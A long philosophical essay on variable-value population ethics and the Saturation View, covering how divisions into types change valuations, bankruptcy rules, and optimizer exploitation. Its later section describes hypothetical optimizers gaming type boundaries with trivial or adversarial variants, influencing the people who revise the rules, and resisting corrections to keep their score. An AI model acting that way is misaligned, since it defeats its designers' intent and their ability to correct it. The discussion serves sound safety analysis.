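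Variable-value views avoid the repugnant conclusion, because no number of lives barely worth living can raise g above its upper limit. But they can imply that adding a person whose life is worth living but below average makes things worse, even if nobody else is affected. They can also imply that adding a few people with miserable lives is better than adding many people with mildly good ones, which is known as the Sadistic Conclusion. A rule that adds up rising curves for separate types has neither problem, since any life with positive wellbeing raises the total for its type.

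Sider shows that a rule can give additional people less value as the population grows and still count every addition of a happy person as an improvement. His "geometrism" lists people with positive wellbeing from best off to worst off and divides each person's wellbeing by a number that grows steadily down the list. But this gives more weight to the better off. Greaves points out that if one person has a wellbeing of 100 and another has 20, moving both to 60 makes the world worse under geometrism. Sider devised the rule as a counterexample and doesn't endorse it.

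Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, put numbers on two views of this kind. They imagine a vast future full of people much happier than anyone today, and ask whether adding one happy present-day professor would make history as a whole worse. They expect readers to answer no. But the professor lowers the average, so a variable-value view gives that answer only if g is still rising fast enough to make up for the loss. For the curve g(n) = 1 − e<sup>−n/α</sup>, this requires α to be at least about 2.35 trillion.

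With that value of α, they compare 10 billion excellent lives with a larger population of N lives that each have 1% as much wellbeing. The larger population is better once

0.01(1 − e<sup>−N/α</sup>) > 1 − e<sup>−10 billion/α</sup>,

which happens at about 1.30 trillion people. Total utilitarianism switches at 1 trillion. Their other view, which gives each person a slightly smaller weight than the next worst-off person, switches at 1.13 trillion. Anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because it allows this kind of trade should therefore be almost as unhappy with either alternative. Spears and Stefánsson call their results suggestive, and they note that capping how much one person's wellbeing can count would escape them. They do not themselves insist that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant.

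The professor example doesn't raise this difficulty for a rule with types, because adding a happy person never lowers the rule's score. But the Saturation View may still end up close to total utilitarianism, because its curve is nearly straight at first and a few trillion people is a small population by MacAskill's standards. It might then imply that a trade much like the one Spears and Stefánsson describe is acceptable, and that such trades become unacceptable only at far larger numbers.

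### Whether wellbeing already includes variety

Variety encourages exploration and learning, and since nobody is certain what is valuable, a varied future is more likely to contain at least something valuable. MacAskill accepts these practical benefits but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for them. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make that allowance. Someone told that everyone in Homogeneity is blissful may still imagine life there as tedious, and so mark it down for tedium that the stated level of wellbeing already takes into account.

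A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that a diverse world seems better because it is better for the people in it. People in the uniform world might be deceived about nearly everything in their lives. If they are not, they live in a duller place and never meet anyone different from themselves, so they would probably be less happy than people in the diverse world.

Another reader, commenting on Forethought's replies, suggests that wellbeing depends partly on a person's surroundings. If a good relationship requires some difference between two people, a world of clones can't contain the best lives, and even a total utilitarian would have to build varied communities. But somebody could still copy a whole community, and the reader doesn't find a universe of repeated, improved Earths obviously worse than a more diverse one.

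This case is a cleaner test than Homogeneity because everyone on the repeated Earths has varied company and nobody is bored, so none of the practical benefits of variety are missing. A rule with diminishing value still gives each new copy less weight than the last. People who think the trillionth Earth is as good as the first have no reason to adopt such a rule, while those who would rather see something else in its place seem to value variety itself.

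### Whether anyone benefits

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better. In the two-person example, one of the chess players becomes a musician and drops from 10 to 9, and the other gains nothing. MacAskill answers, in Forethought's replies, that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that a strict ban on such values would also exclude the intrinsic value of art, knowledge and nature. He adds that people make the same trade within their own lives when they choose many different wonderful experiences, accepting that some moments will fall short of the best possible one in exchange for a richer life as a whole.

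Unlike those moments, separate people do not share a life that one of them can look back on. MacAskill knows this, and relies on the utilitarian idea that the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental. Someone who rejects that idea will find the comparison unconvincing.

One critic has developed Thornley's objection using two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good for the person who has it, so neither person has reason to prefer one world to the other. The critic argues that calling the first world better means imagining a spectator who can see into both rooms and enjoys the contrast. The critic calls this spectator a "reified referent", a being that exists only in language but is given a say in moral questions.

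Nobody experiences the total of everyone's wellbeing either, so the argument might seem to rule out adding as well. The critic answers that a total at least counts things somebody feels, whereas a discount for similarity depends on a relation nobody feels. But inequality between the two rooms is also a relation nobody feels. Anyone who thinks 6 units of wellbeing in each room is better than 2 in one and 10 in the other, simply because it is more equal, already accepts that such relations can matter.

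The objection is harder to answer when existing people lose out for the sake of variety. A rule that counts whole lives as instances can favour people with very unusual lives over people who are worse off but live like many others, even when the unusual people gain less. MacAskill calls the two groups "weirdos" and "normies", and this problem is a major reason why Forethought's draft leans towards counting experiences instead of lives. A reader raised a similar worry that, among a billion people with equally good, middling lives, all extra resources might go to a few because the world has no wealthy tycoons yet. MacAskill concedes that this can happen, but points out that a rise in wellbeing doesn't by itself change a life's type, and that with types held fixed his view never counts inequality as an improvement.

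### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

Separability is the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not change which option is better. Sider retells an example from James Hudson, in which someone can create a hermit who would have a life worth living but never meet anyone. On the view that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing, creating the hermit is wrong if there were many very happy ancient Egyptians and right if there were many miserable ones. It seems absurd for the choice to depend on the Egyptians, whom it cannot affect.

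Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that, given standard technical conditions, only critical-level views satisfy separability. These views subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing and add up the results; total utilitarianism is the case where that amount is zero. Any rule that values variety must therefore violate either separability or one of the technical conditions. MacAskill gives up separability and doesn't consider this a loss, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives exist.

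With types, however, this dependence is limited. Suppose that somebody can create either 1 unit of music or 0.9 units of games, and that a total of x units of any type has value 2√x. If neither exists yet, music adds 2 and games add 1.90, so music is better. If the Egyptians already had one unit of music, another adds only 0.83, so games are better. If they had only athletics, its value is the same under either option and doesn't affect the choice. The formula x̄ g(n) doesn't limit the dependence in this way, since every Egyptian affects both the average and the population size.

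The remaining dependence doesn't trouble MacAskill. If history already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new. He also speculates that lives similar enough to interact may be, to some degree, parts of the same life, and few people expect separability to hold within a life.

Critics reply that the relevant facts may be impossible to discover. Nobody knows whether distant aliens have lived enough similar lives that another deep, happy life on Earth would add almost no value. MacAskill's preferred version makes such cases rare, because each life affects only a tiny region of the space of types and value diminishes noticeably only after a very large number of similar lives. But the repugnant conclusion also requires vast numbers of lives, so it would be inconsistent to count it against total utilitarianism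 while dismissing this objection.

The problem is worse if the universe is infinite. A reader of Forethought's replies points out that every possible kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, so nothing anyone does could add value. Forethought's draft suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. A new happy life would then add an infinitesimal amount of value. This is enough to rank otherwise equal worlds, but it means the life makes things only very slightly better.

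### Boredom and scope insensitivity

Most people would pay much less than a hundred times the price of one ticket to see the same film a hundred times. Many would also pay much less to save a hundred strangers than a hundred times what they would pay to save one. The first pattern is usually called boredom and the second scope insensitivity. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls boredom an "incredibly important human value" but treats scope insensitivity as a mistake in multiplication. This raises the question of why diminishing value would be right for films but wrong for lives.

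One answer is that a film matters only because of the enjoyment it gives, which falls with repetition, while a stranger's life matters whatever the rescuer feels. But this answer doesn't support diminishing value across people, since a stranger's joy is no smaller because other people have similar joys. People also don't endorse all their boredom. Someone who no longer feels much when listening to a favourite piece of music may wish the old response would come back.

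A rule with types can treat the two cases differently if its types are narrow. If each stranger's life is its own type and has one unit of wellbeing, the curve 2√x gives a score of 2 for saving one stranger and 200 for saving a hundred. If all human lives belong to one type, the score for saving a hundred is only 20, which reproduces the scope insensitivity that Yudkowsky wanted to correct.

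## Why the best mixture depends on the division into types

When the value curve is a logarithm, the best way to divide 100 units of resources between music and games is 50 for each, however inefficient games are. If chess and Go are listed as separate types because they are very different games, each of the three types gets a third of the budget, so games get two thirds. With k types of game on the list, games get k/(k + 1) of the budget, which is 91% for ten types and 99% for 99. Games get a larger share only because the list has changed, even though music and games are the same as before.

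Other curves in the power family behave similarly. Each type receives resources in proportion to its efficiency raised to the power (1 − η)/η, where a higher η means value diminishes faster. If every sort of game yields 0.9 per unit of resources and music yields 1.0, games receive the following share of the budget.

| η | One sort of game | 2 sorts | 10 sorts | 100 sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.006% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
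| 0.1 | 27.9% | 43.7% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 64.3% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 67.8% | 91.3% | 99.1% |

In the top row, the curve is almost a straight line, and games would have to be divided into about 34,000 sorts to get half the budget. In the other rows, the number of sorts soon matters more than η does. Choosing η = 0.5 instead of η = 2 changes the share for games by about four percentage points, while listing one extra sort of game changes it by about 17.

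If a world contains an amount x of games, and games are one type, a little more of them adds value at the rate f′(x). If games are split into k types with x/k in each, the rate is f′(x/k). This is higher than f′(x), because the slope of a strictly concave function falls as its input grows. A budget that was balanced when games were one type therefore has too little in games after the split. The only exception is a type that was getting nothing. Under the curve x/(x + 1), a budget below about 0.054 goes entirely to music, even if the list includes a thousand sorts of game, because the first unit of each sort adds value at a rate of only 0.9, which is less than the rate for music.

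### Splitting and the score of a fixed world

Splitting a type also changes a world's score even if nobody moves any resources. For example, if x units of a type are worth 2√x, a world with 50 units of music and 45 of games scores 27.6 when music and games are the only two types. If games are split into chess and Go, with 22.5 units each, the same world scores 33.1.

This happens under every strictly concave function that gives a missing type a value of zero. Let a and b be positive amounts of two sorts of game. The amount a lies between 0 and a + b, and strict concavity means that the curve at a is above the straight line joining its values at those two points. Since f(0) = 0, this gives

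f(a) > (a/(a + b)) f(a + b).

In the same way,

f(b) > (b/(a + b)) f(a + b).

The two fractions add up to 1, so adding the inequalities gives

f(a) + f(b) > f(a + b).

Splitting a type therefore always raises the score if the world contains some of each part, and merging two types that are both present always lowers it.

The condition f(0) = 0 means that adding an absent type to the list makes no difference. Under curves that break this condition, splitting a type can lower the score. Under the plain logarithm, splitting a type into amounts a and b raises the score only if ab is larger than a + b, so splitting 10 units into halves raises it and splitting 3 units into halves lowers it. Under −1/x, the curve for η = 2, every split lowers the score. Even so, a split can increase the share of resources that the split type should get. In the table, the best budget for η = 2 still moves towards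 games as they are divided into more sorts.

If f(0) = 0 and the curve has a finite slope at zero, splitting can also raise the score only so far. A concave curve never rises above its tangent at zero, so no list of types can score a world higher than the linear rule with that slope. The division therefore matters less under MacAskill's soft saturation, where the curve stays almost straight for a long way, and it starts to matter only when diminishing returns do. On Forethought's example curve, splitting a type that is halfway to its ceiling can raise its contribution by at most about one part in 10,000, however finely it is split.

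### What it takes to ignore the division

Someone might therefore look for a curve on which splitting makes no difference at all. It would have to satisfy

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

for all amounts a and b. Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation, and it leaves very little choice. Splitting an amount into n equal parts gives f(1) = n f(1/n), so f(1/n) is f(1)/n. Putting m of those parts together gives f(m/n) = (m/n) f(1). The curve is thus a straight line at every fraction. Any other amount lies between two fractions that can be as close together as one likes, so if more of a good never lowers the score, the curve must be straight there too. Hence f(x) = cx for some constant c, which is the linear rule, and the best world again spends the whole budget on music.

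Some condition of this kind is necessary, because Cauchy's equation also has solutions that aren't straight lines. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) use such a function in one of their counterexamples in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*. It has no upper or lower bound on any interval, however short. If it gave the value of music, then for any number, however large, some amount of music between 1.00 and 1.01 units would be worth more than that number, and another amount would be worth less than its negative. Requiring an upper or a lower bound on even one interval excludes these functions. Concavity therefore excludes them too, because a concave function has a lower bound between any two positive amounts.

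Replacing the sum of one term per type with another formula doesn't help. Suppose a rule of any form scores worlds by the amount of each type they contain, and splitting or merging types never changes the score. Then merging all the types in a world into one leaves its score the same. Only the total remains after the merger, so any two worlds with equal totals get the same score. If larger totals also score higher, the best world is the one with the largest total. With 100 units of resources, that is the world with only music.

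A rule might not need to be indifferent to every split if one division into types is correct. Somebody who holds that music and games are the real types can add chess and Go together as games and ignore any finer list. The rule then gives a definite mixture, but its proponent has to defend that division against people who would divide the types differently. Rules that use only the amount of each type give either a linear verdict or one that depends on the list of types. The proposed repairs add information, such as a size for each type or a measure of how similar types are.

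### Dividing ever more finely

How much the list of types can change the score depends on the curve f. Suppose a budget B is split equally among n types, each with an efficiency of 1. The score is then n f(B/n), which the next table shows for B = 100.

| Curve for each type | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.99 | 50 | 99 |
| log(1 + x) | 4.6 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
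| log x | 4.6 | 0 | −46,052 |

For x<sup>p</sup> with p between 0 and 1, the score is n<sup>1−p</sup>B<sup>p</sup>, which grows without limit as n increases. With the square root (p = 0.5), quadrupling the number of types doubles the score. A small world with a long list of types can therefore outscore a much larger one with a short list, and comparing the two makes sense only if both are scored with the same list.

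For x/(x + 1), the score is nB/(n + B). It is half of B when there are as many types as units of budget, and it approaches B, the score under the linear rule, as n grows. The score also approaches B for log(1 + x) and any other curve that starts at zero with a slope of 1. This is because the amount in each type shrinks towards zero, where the curve is almost straight, so diminishing returns have almost no effect.

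Dividing goods into more sorts can eliminate games even if the list divides music and games equally. Suppose the curve is x/(x + 1), games yield 0.9, and music and games each have n sorts. Games become worth funding only once each sort of music has received about 0.054 units. If n is 1,849 or more, 100 units of resources run out before then, so the best world contains music and no games. If the sorts of music differ only in tiny details, that world is effectively a monoculture. Under the power family, by contrast, splitting both goods into the same number of sorts leaves their shares unchanged.

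Diminishing value favors a mixture of music and games only when the division into types falls between two extremes. If every instance is its own type, the curve applies to each life or experience separately, and if one type covers everything, it applies to the grand total.

With the plain logarithm, the score is n log(B/n), which rises until n = B/e, where e is about 2.718, and then falls. For a budget of 100, the best number of types is 37. But this number depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring the same budget in units a tenth as large makes B = 1,000 and the best number 368. Changing the unit adds the same constant to the score of every type. This doesn't change the ranking of worlds when the list of types is fixed, but with a longer list, the constant is added more times.

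If the curve limits how much value each type can add, the division into types also limits the total value of a world. The simplified version of the Saturation View that Forethought uses for illustration has nine types, each with the curve x/(x + 1), so no world can score more than 9. Splitting each type into four, each with its own curve, would raise the limit to 36.

The division into types affects which gambles are worth taking. If music and games are the only types, the best mixture from 100 units is worth risking only if the gamble has at least about a 98% chance of success. Suppose we instead divide games into a hundred types, and the games in that same world are spread evenly over them. The world now scores 32.6 out of a possible 101, so a gamble with a 33% chance of a nearly perfect world, and otherwise nothing, would be better than keeping it.

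### Averaging over the types

Longer lists of types tend to raise a sum. The power mean divides by the number of types to correct for this, but its score still depends on the length of the list. If a budget B is split equally among n types, each with an efficiency of 1, every type has B/n, so the mean is B/n for every value of p. Doubling the number of types on the list therefore halves the score of the same world.

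For a world with 50 units of music and 50 of games, the power mean is 50 at any p. If games are split into chess and Go, with 25 units each, the mean falls to 33.3 at p = 1, 32.4 at p = 0.5, 31.5 at p = 0 and 30 at p = −1. Even the arithmetic mean (p = 1) falls, because the total stays at 100 while the number of types rises from two to three. Adding a type that the world lacks to the original list also lowers the mean, to 22.2 at p = 0.5 and to zero at p = 0 or below.

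The penalty has exceptions. If a world has 100 units of music and one of games, its geometric mean is 10, and listing the music as two types with 50 units each raises this to 13.6, because both new types are far above the old average. Even so, dividing by n does not change which world is best under a given list, because every world is divided by the same n. The best allocation of the budget therefore still depends on the list. At p = 0, music gets half of the resources when games are one type and a third when they are two.

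### Dividing an estate among claimants

Economists study a closely related problem in bankruptcy. A failed firm leaves an estate E that is smaller than the sum of its creditors' claims, and a division rule decides how much each creditor gets. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of these problems to a 1982 article by O'Neill. Creditors correspond to types, and their claims to the amount of each type. A bank can split one claimant into two by transferring part of its claim to a subsidiary, and a married couple can merge two claimants into one by presenting themselves as a single creditor.

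De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, shows that creditors can gain either by splitting a claim or by merging claims. Suppose the claims are 100, 200, 300 and 400. Under a rule from the Talmud, an estate of 400 gives the creditors 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the last creditor poses as two people who each claim 200, each gets 87.5, which raises the creditor's total from 125 to 175. With an estate of 700, the two creditors with the smallest claims can gain by merging instead. They get about 167 between them if they claim separately, and 200 if they submit one claim for 300.

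O'Neill proved that the proportional rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of their claim, is the only one that avoids this. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, list the conditions of the theorem:

- Merging several claims, or splitting one claim among new claimants, never changes the combined award.
- The rule is symmetric, so the names of the claimants don't matter.
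- Awards vary continuously.
- Awards use up the whole estate.
- Adding somebody with a claim of zero makes no difference to the others.

Later work showed that most of these conditions are unnecessary. According to de Frutos, O'Neill needed continuity at only one point, and Chun found that the condition about zero claims follows from the others. De Frutos then dropped symmetry and continuity too, but still required that the awards be non-negative and add up to the estate, and that immunity to merging and splitting hold for every bankruptcy problem with any finite number of creditors.

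The proof resembles the one for value curves. Merging all the other creditors into one can't change what the remaining creditor gets, so the remaining creditor's award depends only on their own claim, the total of all claims and the estate, E. If the total splits into t equal claims, each must receive E/t, and a creditor holding s of them receives sE/t. If a creditor's share of the total isn't a ratio of whole numbers, their award lies between the awards for slightly smaller and slightly larger shares that are.

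Ju and colleagues weaken the conditions further, requiring only three potential claimants and immunity to merging and splitting by pairs. They also replace the requirement of non-negative awards with a weaker one, that at least one claimant's award has an upper or a lower bound when the estate and the total of the claims stay fixed. In *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, Calleja et al. (2022) consider merging and splitting only among identical claimants. Immunity to this singles out the proportional rule when all claims are positive fractions, and adding either continuity or the condition that a larger claim never receives a smaller award extends the result to all claims. The argument from Cauchy's equation likewise used only splits into equal parts.

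In 1985 the economist Hervé Moulin introduced a weaker condition, which lets a group move claims among its members but keeps the number of claimants fixed. Equal division meets this condition because it ignores the size of the claims. It fails when claimants can split, because a claimant who splits in two gets two shares. The logarithm treats types the same way, giving each an equal part of the budget. Ju and colleagues show that, with at least three claimants, Moulin's condition yields the proportional rule if the awards use up the estate, are bounded on one side, and give nothing to anyone who claims nothing.

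The shape of the rule also determines whether claimants can gain by merging or splitting their claims. De Frutos considers rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and give any subgroup the same awards when it divides its joint award again. Under such a rule, claimants cannot gain by merging if each award is a concave function of the claim, and cannot gain by splitting if the function is convex, meaning that its slope rises. Only a linear function prevents both. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, finds the same pattern in a new family of rules with one adjustable number. Half of the family is merging-proof and the other half is splitting-proof, and only the proportional rule belongs to both halves.

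Cryptocurrency networks face this problem when they divide rewards among the computers that maintain them, because an operator can register any number of identities. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) finds that operators can gain by splitting into several identities if rewards are proportional to the square root of computing power, and by merging if rewards are proportional to its square. Under the square-root rule, if one of two equal operators registered as four equal identities, its share would rise from half to two thirds. Under the square rule, if two of three equal operators merged, their combined share would rise from two thirds to four fifths. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) reports that proportional sharing is the only rule that prevents both while treating operators symmetrically, paying no negative rewards and staying within budget.

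For creditors, the theorem leads to a reasonable rule. Zumer and colleagues describe the proportional rule as the most widely used in practice, and it gives something to every creditor with a claim. A valuing rule with the same immunity leads to a world containing only music. The cases differ because creditors' claims are already fixed, whereas a planner chooses how much of each type will exist.

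The theorem also has a version for combining several people's probability estimates, where Ju and colleagues interpret immunity as a saving in information. If a group pools its estimates with a weighted average, the pooled chance of rain is the same whether its members report one figure for rain or separate figures for drizzle and downpour, so nobody has to collect the finer figures. A linear valuing rule has the same advantage, since it needs only the total amount of games in a world. Under a strictly concave curve, someone who lists chess and Go separately also has to know how much there is of each.

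## How an optimizer can exploit the division

Applying diminishing returns to each type requires a way to tell types apart, which could be a written list, a numerical test or a computer program that sorts experiences into classes. Any of these will put some boundaries in odd places, such as between two pieces of music that nobody could tell apart. This does little harm as long as nobody looks for such cases, but an optimizer will find them, because the first units of each new type add the most value and a trivial difference is usually the easiest way to get a new type.

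The more changes an optimizer searches, the more misplaced boundaries it finds. Suppose one in a million small changes to a piece of music crosses a misplaced boundary between types. A search through a thousand changes will probably find none, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, discuss the general problem, known as the optimizer's curse. Every method of rating plans makes some errors, so the highest-rated plan tends to be overrated, and more so when there are more plans. They think this is tolerable for a person choosing among three research projects, but not for a machine that searches all possible plans. Misplaced boundaries make the problem worse because the score is a sum over types, and a single world can exploit all of the boundaries at once.

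### Ninety-eight versions of the same music

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, music yields 1.0 per unit and games yield 0.9. There are also 98 trivial variants of music, which yield 0.999 each and differ only in a background hum that no listener notices. The rule counts each variant as a type, and an amount x of any type is worth √x. Under this curve, resources are proportional to efficiency, and the efficiencies add up to

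1.0 + 0.9 + 98 × 0.999 = 99.802.

Games therefore get 0.9/99.802, or about 0.9% of the budget, and almost identical music gets the other 99.1%. Without the variants, games would get 47.4%.

If E is the sum of the efficiencies and B is the budget, type i gets Be<sub>i</sub>/E and adds e<sub>i</sub>√(B/E) to the score. The best possible score is therefore √(BE), which rises with every variant added. The last column of the table gives the same worlds' scores when all the variants are counted as music.

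| Variants of music | Share for games | Score under the rule | Score if variants count as music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 31.0% | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 34.5 | 12.2 |
| 98 | 0.9% | 99.9 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 316.4 | 10.3 |

A world with only ordinary music scores 10. As the number of variants grows, the score keeps rising, even though the world is approaching the monoculture that diminishing returns were supposed to prevent. In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill describes the extreme case, in which the rule treats only perfect duplicates as the same and the best future is a huge number of almost identical lives.

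The result also depends on music having more easily produced variants than games. Under this curve, an equal number of variants of each would leave their shares almost unchanged, but the rule's mistakes are unlikely to be split evenly between them.

### What would block it

Trivial variants would attract few resources if they cost much more than ordinary music, but under the square root the difference has to be very large. For games to keep 40% of the budget, each of the 98 variants would have to cost 280 times as much as music. Under x/(x + 1), a variant gets nothing if its cost is above a certain threshold, but that threshold rises with the budget. With a budget of 1 unit, a variant is worth funding until it costs about 2.3 times as much as music. With a budget of 100, the threshold is about 2,500 times, because music and games are then so plentiful that more of either adds very little.

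Making the optimizer spend part of its budget once to design each variant doesn't help much either. With one variant available, the best score under the square root is √(2.899 × the remaining budget), which is higher than the original 13.8 as long as at least 65.5 units remain. An optimizer would therefore give up as many as 34 of its 100 units for a single version of music that the rule counts as new, and adding a faint hum would take far fewer.

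A rule that ignores trivial differences is more effective. Value adds up linearly within a type, so if the variants count as music, an optimizer has no reason to choose them, because they yield 0.999 and ordinary music yields 1.0. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) does something similar in training language models, checking that a model has used the strategy it names before rewarding it for variety. Ignoring every trivial difference is hard, however. If the designer finds 90 of the 98 variants and merges them with music, the remaining eight still limit games to 9% of the budget.

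### Recoloured pixels and alien boredom

Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) gives an example of a difference that shouldn't count. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky suggests that novelty has to do with learning something new, which a recoloured level doesn't offer. But a rule that compared screens pixel by pixel would count each recolouring as a new type. An ordinary screen can show about 16.8 million colours, so changing the colour of the sky alone could produce that many types.

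The essay then imagines aliens who really find each recolouring new. Humans would see most of their civilisation as doing the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who get bored more easily than humans. They might look at one day in one human life and have no interest in the rest of humanity.

The pixel-by-pixel rule and the first group of aliens could produce exactly the same world, but they are different problems because the person who wrote the pixel rule made a mistake. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the result specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. The person who wrote the pixel rule could look at a million recoloured levels, say that this was not what they meant, and write a better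 rule.

The aliens described their values accurately. They wanted recoloured levels and got them, so by their standards the world is full of variety and nobody has gamed the rule. An even more accurate description would only produce the same world more reliably. Humans who disliked that world could argue with the aliens or bargain over resources, but they couldn't point to an error in the rule.

With an artificial optimizer, the same events can fit both descriptions. Suppose a designer trains a system to value variety, and the system ends up with a narrower idea of sameness than the designer has. To the designer, the training failed to convey the right concept, while the system is acting on its own values. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that an AI capable of boredom would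 not be bored by the same things as a human.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not come to value variety for its own sake, even though trying new things is a good way to find better ones. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods as long as the search was useful, and then use the best one for the rest of time.

### Other ways to exploit the types

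An optimizer can't add types to a short, fixed list, but it can disguise one type as another if the program that sorts experiences into types learned to do so from examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on machine learning, explains how this works with pictures. The calculations used to train an image classifier can also be used to find which pixels to adjust to change its answer. Adjustments too small for a person to notice can make the classifier confidently give the wrong label.

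Suppose music and games are the only two types, and a slightly altered piece of music counts as a game while yielding 0.999 per unit. That is more than any actual game yields, so the optimizer gives it all the resources meant for games. The best score rises by only 2.6%, from 13.78 to 14.14, but actual games disappear. A designer watching the score would see nothing unusual, and the program would report a healthy mixture of the two types.

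Testing the program on ordinary examples may not reveal the weakness. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no errors on 10 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions, so it would misclassify some points. An optimizer searching for those points would be much more likely to find them than random testing, which was very unlikely to.

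If people sometimes revise the list of types, an optimizer could also try to influence the revisions. In the music-and-games example, persuading them to list one variant of music as a separate type is worth up to 34 units of resources, the same as designing a variant that the rule already accepts. Very careful judges might not be enough to prevent this. Turner and Baker imagine people who spend 5,000 years evaluating a single plan, and argue that some possible plan would still impair their thinking and make them return a huge score.

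Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function, whatever reward function it might have later. An agent that judged the future by today's list of types would gain nothing from getting a longer list tomorrow. However, it might have a reason to resist corrections. If today's list mistakenly includes the 98 variants, a corrected list would lead later planners to fund games properly, which would reduce the score under today's list from 99.9 to 13.8.

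With harms, an optimizer benefits instead from having fewer types. If a rule subtracts √x points for an amount x of each type of harm, one unit each of 100 types loses 100 points, but 100 units of a single type loses only 10. An optimizer can therefore improve its score by making harms more alike, or by getting the rule to group them together. One more unit of the merged harm then subtracts only about 0.05 points, which Forethought calls "cheap suffering".

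### Whether a shared concept of sameness would prevent this

All these strategies involve an optimizer pursuing a high score. Perhaps an optimizer that cared about variety itself, and understood it as people do, would have no reason to use them. Turner makes a more general version of this argument in a follow-up essay on the blog TurnTrout. In his example, a mother who wants her child to work hard at school could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about what she would rate as working hard. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, it starts to look for anything that would raise the rating, including mistakes in the mother's judgment. The first child has no reason to exploit those mistakes, because doing so wouldn't be working hard.

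Turner adds that a value doesn't need to be perfectly defined to guide behaviour well. Two people can both like candy while having somewhat different ideas of what counts as candy, and neither searches for strange objects that would accidentally trigger that liking. An agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid plans likely to fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.

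Turner's argument seems right about deliberate trickery. An optimizer that saw a recoloured level as the same level would gain nothing by making more recoloured levels or persuading anyone to count them. But an optimizer could agree with people about every familiar case and still disagree about cases that nobody has considered, such as tiny differences between digital minds. While looking for easy ways to add variety, it would find those cases and sincerely regard them as new. A small disagreement could matter a great deal, since wrongly counting one variant of music as a separate type cuts the share for games from 47% to 31%. A slightly odd definition does little damage with candy because people don't redesign the world around it.

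Turner would answer that sensible agents don't search through every possible plan for the one with the highest score. A festival organiser who values variety and compares five programmes is unlikely to choose one made up of imperceptible hums. But the organiser is safe partly because the search is limited. The rule still ranks the world of near-identical music highest, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find it.

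Even a perfect copy of the human concept might have weak points. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports a study in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small changes to pictures, then calculated which slightly larger changes would still alter the classifiers' answers. The same changes also altered people's answers, while random changes of equal size had no effect. The changes measured at most 30 on the researchers' scale, on which two pictures typically differ by about 130. The participants saw each picture for no more than 0.8 seconds, so they might have judged better with more time. Recognising an animal at a glance is also a different task from deciding whether two lives are alike. Still, the study suggests that some human categories are closer together than they seem, and that a search can find small changes that move something from one category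 to another.

People also disagree about what counts as repetition. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether it described the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Another reader pointed out that some players enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times while others need each new *Final Fantasy*, and thought it would waste resources to give the first group *Final Fantasy 777* when they would be happy with *Mario Kart 9*. An optimizer that learned from the *Mario Kart* players how much novelty a world needs might leave the *Final Fantasy* players very bored.

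## Evidence from networks, funding rules, language models and human choices

Several real systems allocate by category, much like the imaginary optimizer that fills a world with almost identical music. Internet protocols divide capacity among connections, a method of funding public projects takes the square root of each account's donation, and some training programs reward language models for each class of answer separately. In each of these systems, someone can gain by having more categories. Psychologists have also found that people tend to spread ordinary choices evenly over whatever categories they see.

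### Opening more internet connections

When an internet link receives more data than it can carry, it drops some and the senders slow down. Most senders follow the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which adjusts the speed of each connection separately. A connection, or flow, is one transfer of data between two programs, and one person can open many at once.

In 1997 the mathematician Frank Kelly analysed a way of sharing capacity called proportional fairness. In its simplest form, it chooses data rates x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> for n connections so as to maximise

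log x<sub>1</sub> + log x<sub>2</sub> + … + log x<sub>n</sub>

without overloading any link. On a single link the slopes 1/x<sub>i</sub> must all be equal, so each connection gets the same rate. TCP also gives roughly equal rates to connections that share a link and have similar delays.

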